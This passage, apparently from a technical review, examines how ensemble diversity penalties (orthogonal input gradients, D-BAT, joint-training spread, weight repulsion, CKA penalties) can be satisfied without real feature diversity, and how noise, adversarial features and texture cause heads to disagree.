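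The derivation from random noise is still correct. Noise changes the two scores by δ<sub>a</sub> + δ<sub>n</sub> and δ<sub>a</sub> − δ<sub>n</sub>, and the covariance of these changes is the variance of δ<sub>a</sub> minus the variance of δ<sub>n</sub>, or σ² − σ² = 0. The covariance is zero only because the noise alters the corner pixel as much as the ground. If the noise resembled natural variation, δ<sub>n</sub> would be 0 and the two changes would be perfectly correlated.

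The table compares several pairs at the training points.

| Pair of heads | Dot product | Squared cosine | When they disagree on natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and a | 1 | 1 | never |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | when ground and animal conflict |
| a + n and a − n | 0 | 0 | never |
| a + 3n and a − 3n | −8 | 0.64 | never |
| a and 2a − a³ | −1 | 1 | never |

With the dot product, increasing the weights on n keeps lowering the loss without changing predictions on any photograph. Something else, such as a limit on training time or a penalty on large weights, has to stop the weights from growing.

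Fitting the labels doesn't prevent this. In a linear head, the training loss has no effect on the weight for n, because n is always 0, so the diversity term alone sets that weight. A penalty on large weights would favor the wanted pair, since the squared weights of a + n add up to 2 and those of b to only 1. But this comparison assumes the animal is available as a single number. In a real photograph, a network has to compute the animal from many pixels, while it can use the corner pixel directly.

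Ross and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that when data occupy fewer dimensions than the input space, decision boundaries can be orthogonal and still equivalent in the dimensions that matter. They show this with points on a curved surface in three-dimensional space, where the ordinary penalty produced boundaries that differed only slightly on the surface. Mucsányi and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the data lie on a line in a plane. Two decision boundaries can cross that line at the same point, at right angles to each other, and divide the data in the same way.

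### How many heads can share one feature

More unused directions allow more heads to share the same feature. With three unused inputs, n<sub>1</sub>, n<sub>2</sub> and n<sub>3</sub>, there can be four:

- a + n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> + n<sub>3</sub>
- a + n<sub>1</sub> − n<sub>2</sub> − n<sub>3</sub>
- a − n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> − n<sub>3</sub>
- a − n<sub>1</sub> − n<sub>2</sub> + n<sub>3</sub>

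The weights of any two of these heads match in two places and have opposite signs in the other two, so their dot product is zero. All four heads output a on natural photographs. In general, M heads can share one real feature and be mutually orthogonal if there are M − 1 unused directions. Fewer are not enough, because M orthogonal gradients need M dimensions and the shared feature provides only one.

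The weights on unused inputs can be small and still make the input gradients orthogonal. Suppose one head adds 0.1 times each of a hundred unused pixels to a, and another head subtracts the same amount from a. The dot product of their input gradients is 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem with another method that enforces orthogonality. Two vectors can share a few large entries and become orthogonal through small values in the remaining positions, probably without changing what they represent.

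The squared cosine can be made small even if each head's addition is chosen independently. Suppose the heads share a component of length 1, and each adds its own random unused direction with length 3. Random directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with many dimensions, so the cosine between two heads is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 and its square is 0.01. The dot product stays near 1 because the random additions don't cancel the shared component.

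Real images lie near a curved surface, so the unused directions differ from one image to the next, but two classifiers can still differ only in those directions. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that for any classifier there is another that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily different explanation maps. A person who chooses between heads by looking at such maps, for example heat maps, could therefore see different explanations for two heads that behave the same on natural images.

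Images leave many directions in pixel space unused. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used the distances between each image and its nearest neighbors to estimate how many dimensions several datasets vary along. A standard image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 150,528 pixel values, but the estimate was only 26 to 43 dimensions. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, it was 7 to 13. If ImageNet varies along 43 dimensions, the other 150,485 would allow 150,486 heads with mutually orthogonal input gradients that all use the same real feature.

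These estimates may be much too low. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites later work that found that nearest-neighbor methods severely underestimate dimension. A newer method, based on models that generate images by removing noise, gives 66 dimensions for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Even the higher figure leaves 632 of the 784 pixel dimensions unused.

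Trained networks respond to directions like these. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that many MNIST pixels are always 0, like n, yet the input gradients in its analysis spanned the whole input space, including those pixels. A diversity penalty therefore only needs to adjust the sensitivity to unused directions that networks already have.

### What happened on the collages

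The existence of these solutions doesn't mean that training will find them. The main test comes from the collages of Teney and colleagues, on which ordinary networks used only the handwritten digit. Each collage has four tiles:

- a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST;
- a 0 or 1 from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers;
- a pullover or a coat from Fashion-MNIST;
- a car or a truck from CIFAR-10.

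In the 51,200 training collages, all four tiles match the label. In each of the four test sets, which have 10,240 collages each, only one tile matches the label and the others are random, so a model's accuracy on the four sets shows which tiles it uses. Teney and colleagues shrank the collages to 16 × 16 grayscale pixels, trained small, fully connected networks on them, and applied the dot-product penalty directly to the pixels. To find the highest accuracy they could expect, they also trained the same kind of network on collages in which only one tile predicted the label.

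The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test set, in percent, averaged over five runs for the ensembles.

| Models trained | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, no penalty | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| 8, with penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
| 16, with penalty | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 | 72.9 |
| 32, with penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
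| 64, with penalty | 95.5 | 80.9 | 70.7 | 60.8 | 77.0 |
| 96, with penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |
| Only one tile predictive | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |

The penalty did lead some models to use tiles that ordinary training ignored, and these models also specialized. In a more detailed breakdown with 32 models, the best one on house numbers scored 79.3% on them but only about 51% on handwritten digits and on vehicles. The best vehicle model was less specialized, also scoring 56.1% on clothes.

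Every score in the table belongs to the model with the highest accuracy on that test set, so one row usually describes four different models. Teney and colleagues defend this choice by saying they want to know what an ideal selection method could achieve. Lucky selection can't explain the results, since the best of 96 models guessing at random would score about 51%. The table doesn't show how many of the 96 models learned something useful, but Teney and colleagues report that more of them relied on the handwritten digits and clothes than on the other two tiles. Someone with only a few labeled examples would struggle to find the best vehicle model, which is right 61.7% of the time.

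Teney and colleagues first trained the models one after another, penalizing each new model for resembling earlier ones. Each model used a different pixel of the handwritten digit, and none moved to another tile, even after they had trained a very large number. Two pixels of the same digit give orthogonal gradients, and both vary in natural data, but they don't represent two concepts. Training all the models at once worked much better, unlike with D-BAT.

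The results also depend on the setup. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) used a smaller network and smoother images, and eight models with the dot-product penalty averaged 64.2%, compared with 73.7% in the earlier experiment. It took 128 models to reach 79.2%, and the squared cosine reached only 71.9% with 1,024 models. They estimate that these collages vary along about 24 of their 256 pixel dimensions. The remaining 232 or so are enough for more than 200 orthogonal heads to share one feature. In their tests, orthogonality alone produced models that each relied on one or a few pixels. This stopped when they also required gradients to follow natural variation.

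Random components in unused directions lower the cosine but not the dot product, which could be one reason the squared cosine gave weaker results. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad also found that the dot product worked better on features from a pretrained network, and say they don't know why.

### Results on photographs and drawings

The evidence from more realistic images is weaker. Teney and colleagues used a dataset of six activities in which the usual setting changes between training and testing, for example from climbing on rock to climbing on ice. They trained 64 small classifiers on features from a pretrained network. The diversity penalty raised the best model's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%, but a penalty on the length of each model's gradient, with no reward for diversity, reached 67.0%. They also chose the penalty strengths using the test set.

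On PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, they trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. With the diversity penalty, the best model's accuracy, averaged over the four styles, rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. To check that the gain didn't come only from choosing models by test accuracy, they took the model that did best on art paintings and had it detect horses and people in a different collection. Its ranking score was 79.7 out of 100, against 74.6 for the best model trained without a penalty and at most 76.3 with the other penalties they tried. This is better evidence than the PACS gain that the diversity penalty itself helped.

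In these experiments, they multiplied each entry of the gradient by the value of the corresponding feature before taking the dot product. This happens to block the simplest version of the black-pixel trick. At a training point where a = 1 and n = 0, the multiplied gradients of a + n and a − n are both (1, 0, 0), so the heads count as copies. The multiplication doesn't help if two features, c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>, are always equal but not zero. One head can then add c<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>2</sub> to a and another can subtract it without changing either head's output, but their multiplied gradients still differ. A shared extractor trained with the penalty could create such duplicate features itself.

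### Why gradients should predict disagreement, and when they don't

Teney and colleagues defend the method with a first-order Taylor expansion, which extends a function in a straight line from a known point. For a new input x near a training input x<sub>0</sub>,

f(x) ≈ f(x<sub>0</sub>) + (x − x<sub>0</sub>) · ∇f(x<sub>0</sub>)

All the models fit the label at x<sub>0</sub>, so their first terms are about equal. Any difference between two models f and g at x must then come from (x − x<sub>0</sub>) · (∇f − ∇g). If the gradients differ, the predictions should move further apart as x moves away from the training data.

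This works for the heads a and b. Going from a cow on grass, (1, 1, 0), to a cow on sand, (−1, 1, 0), is a step of (−2, 0, 0). The gradients differ by (1, −1, 0), and the dot product is −2, which is the difference between the two heads' scores for a cow on sand. For a + n and a − n, the gradients differ by (0, 0, 2), so the dot product is 0 for this step and for every other step between natural photographs, because none of them changes n. The argument therefore requires the gradients to differ along directions in which natural inputs differ, which orthogonality doesn't ensure.

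The expansion also becomes unreliable over longer distances. For a photograph with equal amounts of grass and sand, where a = 0, expanding the heads a and 2a − a³ around a = 1 gives scores of 0 and 2, but both heads output 0. A photograph of a cow in the desert differs from every training photograph in thousands of pixels at once, and a deep network's gradient can change many times along the way. Comparing two heads' gradients at the training photographs may therefore be of little use for predicting whether they will disagree on the cow.

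## Apparent diversity between networks that compute the same thing

The heads a + n and a − n need an input that never varies. Two networks can also score as diverse without such an input, because many diversity measures depend on how a network scales, copies or stores a function, as well as on which function it computes.

### Offsets that cancel

Suppose several models predict a number y, such as an animal's weight, and an ensemble averages their predictions f<sub>j</sub> to get f̄. An identity that Krogh and Vedelsby derived in 1994 relates the errors:

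(f̄ − y)² = average of (f<sub>j</sub> − y)² − average of (f<sub>j</sub> − f̄)²

The left side is the ensemble's squared error. On the right, the first term is the average error of the individual models, and the second is their spread around the ensemble's prediction. For a given average error, more spread means a lower ensemble error, so spread seems to be a useful kind of diversity.

But a constant offset between models also produces spread. If two models predict f + c and f − c, where c is a constant, their average is f and their spread is c². Suppose a cow weighs 600 kg, f is 590 and c is 50. The models predict 640 and 540, so their average squared error is (1,600 + 3,600)/2 = 2,600, the spread is 2,500 and the ensemble's squared error is 100. With c = 0, both models would predict 590 and the spread would be 0, but the ensemble's squared error would still be 100. Whatever c is, the two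 models use the same features and rank any group of animals in the same order.

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, use the name "learner collusion" for offsets like these. They vary how much the training loss rewards spread:

loss = average individual error − β · spread

With β = 0, each model trains as if the others didn't exist, which is independent training. With β = 1, the loss equals the ensemble's own error, so the models train jointly. For the pair f + c and f − c, the loss is

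(f − y)² + (1 − β)c²

Independent training therefore pushes c toward zero, while joint training does not constrain it. If β is above 1, a larger c always lowers the loss. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the loss then has no lower bound, including for the usual classification losses.

*Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), a paper on decoding speech from brain recordings, disputes that collusion explains the failures of joint training, because if the joint prediction stays fixed, any gain in spread comes with an equal rise in individual error, and inflating diversity brings no net benefit. This is correct for β = 1, where the loss neither rewards nor penalizes increasing c. In the image experiments of Jeffares and colleagues, diversity under joint training rose early, and individual error fell only later.

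To test whether trained models do this, the researchers trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four tabular datasets, raising β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On test data, the spread stayed low for most values of β but rose sharply as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error.

They then subtracted each model's average offset from the ensemble. These offsets sum to zero, so removing them doesn't change the ensemble's predictions. Subtracting them would remove all the spread between f + c and f − c, but in the jointly trained ensembles it typically removed about half. The other half could be real diversity, or offsets that vary from one input to the next and still cancel.

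Models with canceling offsets also depend on one another. If the ensemble loses the model that predicts 540 kg, the remaining prediction of 640 kg is much worse than the average of 590 kg. When Jeffares and colleagues removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the models at random, the error rose sharply for values of β near 1 and hardly at all for lower values.

Joint training also does worse on new data. On ImageNet, independently trained ensembles were more accurate than jointly trained ones for all eight network types tested, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly. Collusion may not explain the whole gap. On the smaller CIFAR images, joint training also fitted the training data more slowly, which suggests a harder optimization problem. Inflated spread is not always harmful, either. It barely affected the test error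 on one of the tabular datasets, where a single input seemed to carry nearly all the information.

Jeffares and colleagues tried to fix this by leaving out a random share of the models in each training batch, so that no model could depend on a particular other model to cancel its offset. Leaving out enough models lowered the measured diversity, but each model then trained on less data and became weaker, which canceled the benefit.

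Classifiers can inflate diversity in the same way through their confidence. Suppose two heads give "cow" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for a photograph of a cow. Both label it correctly, but the average of their cross-entropies is 0.31 and the cross-entropy of their average prediction is 0.29. Jeffares and colleagues define diversity for classifiers as the difference between these two quantities, which is 0.02 here. The D-BAT loss changes much more. If head 1 gives an unlabeled photograph a "cow" probability of 0.9, the loss falls from 1.71 to 0.87 when head 2 moves from 0.9 to 0.6, although neither head changes its label.

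### One feature in several channels

A shared extractor allows another kind of apparent diversity. Suppose its two output channels, z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub>, both equal a, the ground. Head 1 outputs z<sub>1</sub> and head 2 outputs z<sub>2</sub>. Their gradients with respect to the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal, so the heads satisfy a gradient-orthogonality loss on the features even though both output a for every photograph.

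In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues train heads on a frozen, shared extractor because fine-tuning it with a diversity loss could spread redundant copies of a feature over several channels. The heads would then satisfy the loss without becoming more diverse.

Unlike the black corner pixel, both channels vary from photograph to photograph, but they always vary together, so z<sub>1</sub> − z<sub>2</sub> is always zero. The extractor has created an unused direction in its feature space, and it can create more whenever doing so lowers the loss. With 64 channels, each of 64 heads could read its own copy of the ground.

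Comparing the heads' gradients with respect to the pixels would reveal exact copies. Each channel responds to the pixels in the same way, so the heads have the same pixel gradient, and the squared cosine between their gradients is 1. Comparing the heads' outputs would also work. DivDis trains a shared extractor too, but heads that use copies of one feature give the same labels to the unlabeled photographs, so the mutual information between their predictions stays high.

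### Different weights, same function

The distance between two networks' weights is an even less reliable measure. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes the ground a:

h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, a), h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, −a), output = h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>

If a is positive, h<sub>1</sub> is a and h<sub>2</sub> is 0. If a is negative, h<sub>1</sub> is 0 and h<sub>2</sub> is −a. The network outputs a in both cases. The table lists its weights and those of two other networks that also output a.

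| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| Hidden units swapped | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 4 |
| Input weights times 10, output weights divided by 10 | 10, −10 | 0.1, −0.1 | 12.8 |

Swapping the units reverses the sign of every weight, so these two networks are as different as possible under a measure based on the angle between weight vectors. Rescaling can move the weights any distance. Larger networks have far more equivalent versions, since the units in a layer of 512 can be ordered in more than 10<sup>1166</sup> ways.

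D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, warn that such networks give "a false sense of diversity". They train ensembles with a repulsive term that pushes the members apart, and compare two versions of it. The weight-space version measures the similarity of two members with weights w<sub>i</sub> and w<sub>j</sub> as

k = exp(−|w<sub>i</sub> − w<sub>j</sub>|² / h)

where h sets the range of the repulsion. The similarity is 1 for identical weights and approaches 0 as they move apart. Each training step moves a member toward fitting the data and away from members with similar weights.

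The function-space version replaces the weights in this formula with the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. It computes how the outputs should move apart, then uses the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights to convert that movement into weight changes. A network with swapped or rescaled units has the same outputs as the original, so the similarity between the two is 1 however far apart their weights are.

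D'Angelo and Fortuin wanted better estimates of uncertainty, and the results were mixed. They compared how much ensemble members disagreed on images from an unfamiliar dataset with how much they disagreed on ordinary test images, as a ratio. For networks trained on clothing images, the ratio was 6.4 in an ordinary ensemble, 6.4 to 6.6 with repulsion between weights and 6.9 to 7.0 with repulsion between outputs. On CIFAR-10, repulsion between outputs raised the ratio from 1.67 to between 1.72 and 1.75, but accuracy fell from 85.6% to about 84.8%. Repulsion between weights left the ratio at or slightly below that of the ordinary ensemble.

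This version compares outputs on training inputs, where the ground head and the animal head give the same labels. Heads can therefore satisfy the repulsion by differing only in confidence, as with the offsets above, so the repulsion doesn't specifically favor a head that uses the animal.

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) shows how large the gap between weight diversity and output diversity can be. It studies ensembles whose members share everything except their last layers. Its measure of weight diversity is 0 when the members' weight vectors all lie along one line and 1 when they are all at right angles. In one setting, a penalty on the angles raised this measure from 0.04 to 0.98 without a matching gain in output diversity. Ensembles trained with an objective that targeted the outputs directly recovered much of the missing diversity and were better at detecting inputs very unlike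 the training data.

### A constraint that stopped working on larger networks

David Yunis's thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tests a more refined constraint on weights. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one pattern in the layer's input, called a singular vector, with a strength given by its singular value. Yunis treats the strongest patterns as the features a network has learned, and stops later networks from using them:

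1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. For every layer except the last, store the three strongest input patterns as the columns of a matrix V.
3. Train a new network from fresh weights. At every step, replace the gradient G of each weight matrix with G(I − VV<sup>T</sup>), which removes the part that lies along the stored patterns, and do the same to the weights.
4. Add the new network's three strongest patterns to V, and repeat for up to 50 rounds.

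The first test used the digit-and-vehicle images of Shah and colleagues. Ordinary networks trained on these images rely only on the digit. To see what each network used, Yunis swapped the zeros and ones without changing the labels, then did the same with the cars and trucks. In early rounds, swapping the digits gave nearly 100% error and swapping the vehicles made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles gave more than 60% error, so those networks relied heavily on the vehicles. The method had no unlabeled data and no information about which half of the image to use.

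The first network's strongest patterns were digit detectors. Networks in the middle rounds responded to finer and finer curves in the digits. The strongest patterns shifted to vehicles only after many rounds, when little of the digit remained usable. Most of the intermediate networks thus differed from one another without using a new concept.

The constraint also depended on treating each weight matrix as a matrix. When Yunis flattened the matrices into long vectors before applying the same projection, the networks learned almost nothing about the vehicles. Vectors with so many entries can easily be orthogonal without differing meaningfully.

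For a larger test, Yunis trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on ten ImageNet classes. A linear classifier then used the combined features of all ten networks to sort images from a different dataset, CIFAR-100, into 100 classes. The constrained networks reached 30.4% accuracy, hardly better than the 29.8% reached by ten ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both ensembles beat a single network four times as wide, which reached 25.1%.

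To find out why the constraint hadn't helped, Yunis compared the networks' internal representations using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of images, each network gives a table of how similar its representations of every two images are. CKA is the cosine between two networks' tables. If the rows of X and Y are the two networks' representations of the same images, with the average of each column subtracted, then

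CKA = ‖X<sup>T</sup>Y‖² / (‖X<sup>T</sup>X‖ · ‖Y<sup>T</sup>Y‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Reordering a network's units doesn't change its table, so CKA doesn't mistake a reordered copy for a new network.

By this measure, the constrained networks were about as similar to one another as the ordinary ones. Yunis concludes that the constrained networks had very likely rediscovered the same features in a different order. In any layer after the first, reordering the units in the layer below also rearranges the input patterns, so a stored pattern no longer blocks the feature it came from.

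### Penalizing similar representations

Yunis next used CKA as a penalty, since it had revealed the hidden similarity. The networks were again trained one after another. For each batch, the method picked an earlier network at random and added its CKA with the new network, averaged over selected layers, to the training loss. With the best settings tried, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 35.7%, almost six points above the ordinary ensemble. This is good evidence that the combined features contained more information, though it doesn't show that any single network tracked a property a person could name.

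The penalty did not help in language modeling. Yunis trained ensembles of six small language models on simple stories, then measured how well they predicted text from Simple English Wikipedia. The ordinary ensemble had a cross-entropy of 7.68 (lower is better), and the penalized one had 7.69. Four variants of the penalty, including one that penalized only the most similar layers and one that compared random projections of the representations, scored between 7.69 and 7.72.

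The penalty had lowered the CKA between the language models' representations. Yunis also computed the CKA between the gradients of the prediction loss at the same layers, which show how each representation would have to change to improve the predictions. In the image networks, the penalty lowered this second measure too. In the language models, it stayed as high as in the ordinary ensemble. Yunis takes this as a sign that the models changed their representations in a way that satisfied the penalty but hardly affected their predictions. One possible reason is that the image task left the networks spare capacity for new features, while language modeling left little. Yunis didn't test this explanation separately.

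A simple example shows how networks can lower CKA without learning anything new. Suppose that two networks both represent the ground and the brightness of a photograph, and that these two features are uncorrelated and vary equally. The first network has m copies of the ground and one of the brightness, and the second has one copy of the ground and m of the brightness. Their CKA is

2m / (m² + 1)

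This is 1 when m = 1, about 0.20 when m = 10 and about 0.02 when m = 100. Heads on the two networks can still compute exactly the same functions, because both networks contain the same two features. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two representations can compute the same function while their CKA tends to zero, and that duplicated features are enough to cause this.

Noise can also make equivalent networks look different. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) starts with two representations that are identical except for a rotation, then adds strong, irrelevant noise to one of them. If the original representation has k dimensions and the comparison uses P inputs, CKA falls to at most the order of √(k/P), which is about 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. The noisy representation still contains the original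 one, and a later layer can ignore the noise if it lies in separate dimensions.

Yunis finally tried to diversify the models' predictions, since models that predict differently cannot be computing the same function. The models were still trained one after another, partly because of the collapse that Jeffares and colleagues had found in joint training. Rewarding a new model for differing from the average of its own predictions and an earlier model's gave cross-entropies between 7.66 and 7.69. Giving more weight to words that an earlier model had predicted wrongly or with little confidence gave 7.65 or 7.66. Yunis found no significant improvement over the ordinary ensemble's 7.68 in any of these tests. Yunis thinks the likely problem is that, when a model disagrees with the others, none of these methods can distinguish a different correct prediction from an error.

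## Noise, adversarial features and texture: how to recognize each

Noise, adversarial features and texture leave different signs when they cause two heads to disagree. Researchers can find these signs by altering the photographs, retraining the heads or looking at the photographs on which the heads disagree.

### Noise directions

Some noise directions, such as the corner pixel n, never vary in natural data. The heads a + n and a − n therefore disagree only on artificial inputs.

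Other noise varies from one photograph to the next but carries no information about the label, such as the grain that a camera sensor adds. A head can use grain to memorize individual photographs. Suppose that each photograph's grain is a pattern of length 1 spread over 10,000 pixels, and that the patterns of different photographs are unrelated. Head 1 outputs the ground a, which is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. To satisfy D-BAT, head 2 must reverse head 1 on 100 unlabeled photographs, and this formula does so:

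a − 2 Σ a<sub>i</sub> (g<sub>i</sub> · g)

Here g is the grain of the photograph that head 2 is classifying, and a<sub>i</sub> and g<sub>i</sub> are the ground and grain of unlabeled photograph i.

- On unlabeled photograph i, the matching dot product is 1, so the formula subtracts 2a<sub>i</sub> and head 2 outputs about −a<sub>i</sub>.
- On any other photograph, each dot product is only about 0.01 in size, and the whole correction is typically about 0.2. Head 2's output stays close to a.

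Head 2 therefore fits the training labels as well as head 1 does and disagrees with it on all 100 unlabeled photographs. On new photographs of plain grass or plain sand, the heads almost never disagree. When the ground is unclear, as when a = 0.05, the grain often decides head 2's label, and the heads disagree on about 40% of such photographs, with no pattern. This sign of memorized noise is visible only on photographs outside the unlabeled set.

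### Adversarial features

Unlike grain, an adversarial feature predicts the label on new photographs too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls such a feature useful but non-robust. Let y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let f(x) be the value of a feature on photograph x. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an adversary makes the most damaging small change it can to every photograph.

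A head can rely on such a feature because the training loss rewards anything that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. To show that these features exist in ordinary data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 image, such as a dog, and pick a class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly, until an ordinary classifier labels the image "cat".
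3. Store the image with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned the visible features of these images would mislabel the test images. The network trained on these labels still reached 43.7%, so it must have learned features other than the visible ones.

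The experiment has held up well, with some qualifications. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that the small changes also add faint traces of robust features, which explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), initially skeptical research groups could not refute the main argument, and they eventually replicated and extended the results.

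Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five medical datasets in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Networks trained only on non-robust features reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue images and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, compared with 11% and 50% for guessing. A diversity objective could therefore find many such features in medical images.

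Some adversarial changes don't involve any feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of trained weights. They largely don't affect other networks of the same design trained from different random weights. Disagreement caused by a bug is closer to noise, since it comes from an accident of one training run.

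### Texture

Texture is the least suspicious of the three, because a head that classifies cows by a patch of hide is using a real feature of the cow.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues made texture a standard explanation for the errors of image networks. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Convolutional image networks (CNNs) tended to choose the class of the texture, while people chose the class of the shape.

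Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this conclusion. They point out that the texture covered both the object and the background, making it the stronger signal, and also carried color and pieces of outline. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, rather than making two compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed fine surface detail but preserved edges. It kept 83% after they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller shapes, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. Each piece keeps its texture, so a network that relied mainly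 on texture should have kept more of its accuracy.

These results suggest that the network relied mostly on local shape. But by their own measure, the filter left about half of the texture in place, so the 80% may understate how much the network relied on texture. They also acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial edges. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images did lose a lot of accuracy when the filter removed texture, which makes sense because a field or a residential area looks much like a texture from above.

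A diversity objective can make heads use texture even if ordinary networks rely on other features, as long as texture predicts the label. The resulting difference may be useful. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* tested models on tinted images in which color was a spurious cue. A model limited to small patches scored 13.5%, and a model limited to edges scored 57.3%. Averaging the two gave 48.3%, so using the edge model alone was better than combining them.

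Removing cues from images can show whether two heads rely on different textures. If they do, much of their disagreement should remain after the pieces of a photograph are shuffled, but disappear when a filter smooths the surfaces. Disagreement about outlines should show the opposite pattern.

### Two pairs with equal disagreement

Tests can distinguish between two pairs of heads that a diversity objective scores equally, as in this small example. As before, a is the ground and b is the animal, each either 1 or −1. Each photograph also has a faint pixel pattern, s, with a strength of 0.1 or −0.1, which is too weak for a person to see.

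In the training set, a, b and 10s are always equal, so each predicts the label perfectly. In 400 new photographs, the three properties are independent, and each of the eight combinations occurs 50 times. The animal pair consists of heads a and b, and the pattern pair of heads a and 10s. Each pair disagrees on 200 photographs, and both pairs have the same mutual information and D-BAT loss.

| Test | Animal pair | Pattern pair |
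|---|---|---|
| Photographs in dispute | 200 | 200 |
| In dispute after slight noise | the same 200 | 200, about 32 of them new |
| In dispute after retraining, if the heads find the same features | the same 200 | the same 200 |
| Attribution map of the second head | the animal | specks across the whole photograph |
| Contents of the disputed photographs | 100 cows on sand, 100 camels on grass | 50 of each combination of animal and ground |
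| How often the second head matches the animal | 100% | 50% |

### Slight noise, blur and re-encoding

The noise in the table shifts each of the three values by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. This reverses the sign of the pattern value in about 16% of photographs. About 32 of the 200 disputed photographs therefore stop being disputed, and about 32 others become disputed. The animal value almost never changes sign, because that would take a shift of ten standard deviations.

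The total stays at 200 for both pairs, so the test has to compare the heads photograph by photograph. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Natural Jammers*, 2026) found a similar pattern in real images. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial changes, which makes a network rely less on non-robust features. Of 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 5,002 were classified correctly only by the ordinary network and 2,140 only by the robust one. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the second group, but others replaced them, so its size hardly changed.

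Zhang and colleagues also blurred the photographs to remove fine detail, which raised the ordinary network's accuracy on the second group from 0% to 31.8%. Part of this rise was unavoidable, because accuracy that starts at 0% can only go up. On photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the same filter lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 100% to 85.1%. The network's labels on the disputed photographs were thus more fragile, but a fair test has to account for how often the same change alters undisputed labels.

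Different changes to a photograph reveal different causes of disagreement. Adding fresh noise would preserve most of the disagreement from the head that memorized grain, because the new grain is unrelated to the stored patterns. Averaging each pixel with its neighbors in a 5 × 5 square would remove the disagreement. It would reduce the matching dot product from 1 to about 0.04, which would change head 2's output on an unlabeled photograph from −a to about 0.92a. Lossy compression can have a similar effect because it discards fine detail.

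Adversarial features sometimes survive small changes to an image. Crawford and colleagues altered test images with an ordinary adversarial attack, then applied mild flips, crops, rotations and color changes. The network still gave 95.1% of the images the attacker's label. Of the images made to exploit bugs in one network, 85.7% went back to the correct label.

Mouton and colleagues found much less stability under changes including noise, blur and compression. The accuracy of networks trained only on non-robust features mostly fell to slightly above chance. One likely reason is that Crawford and colleagues tested their networks on changes already used in training, whereas Mouton and colleagues did not. A head trained with blurred photographs could therefore pass a blur test while relying on features that people can't see.

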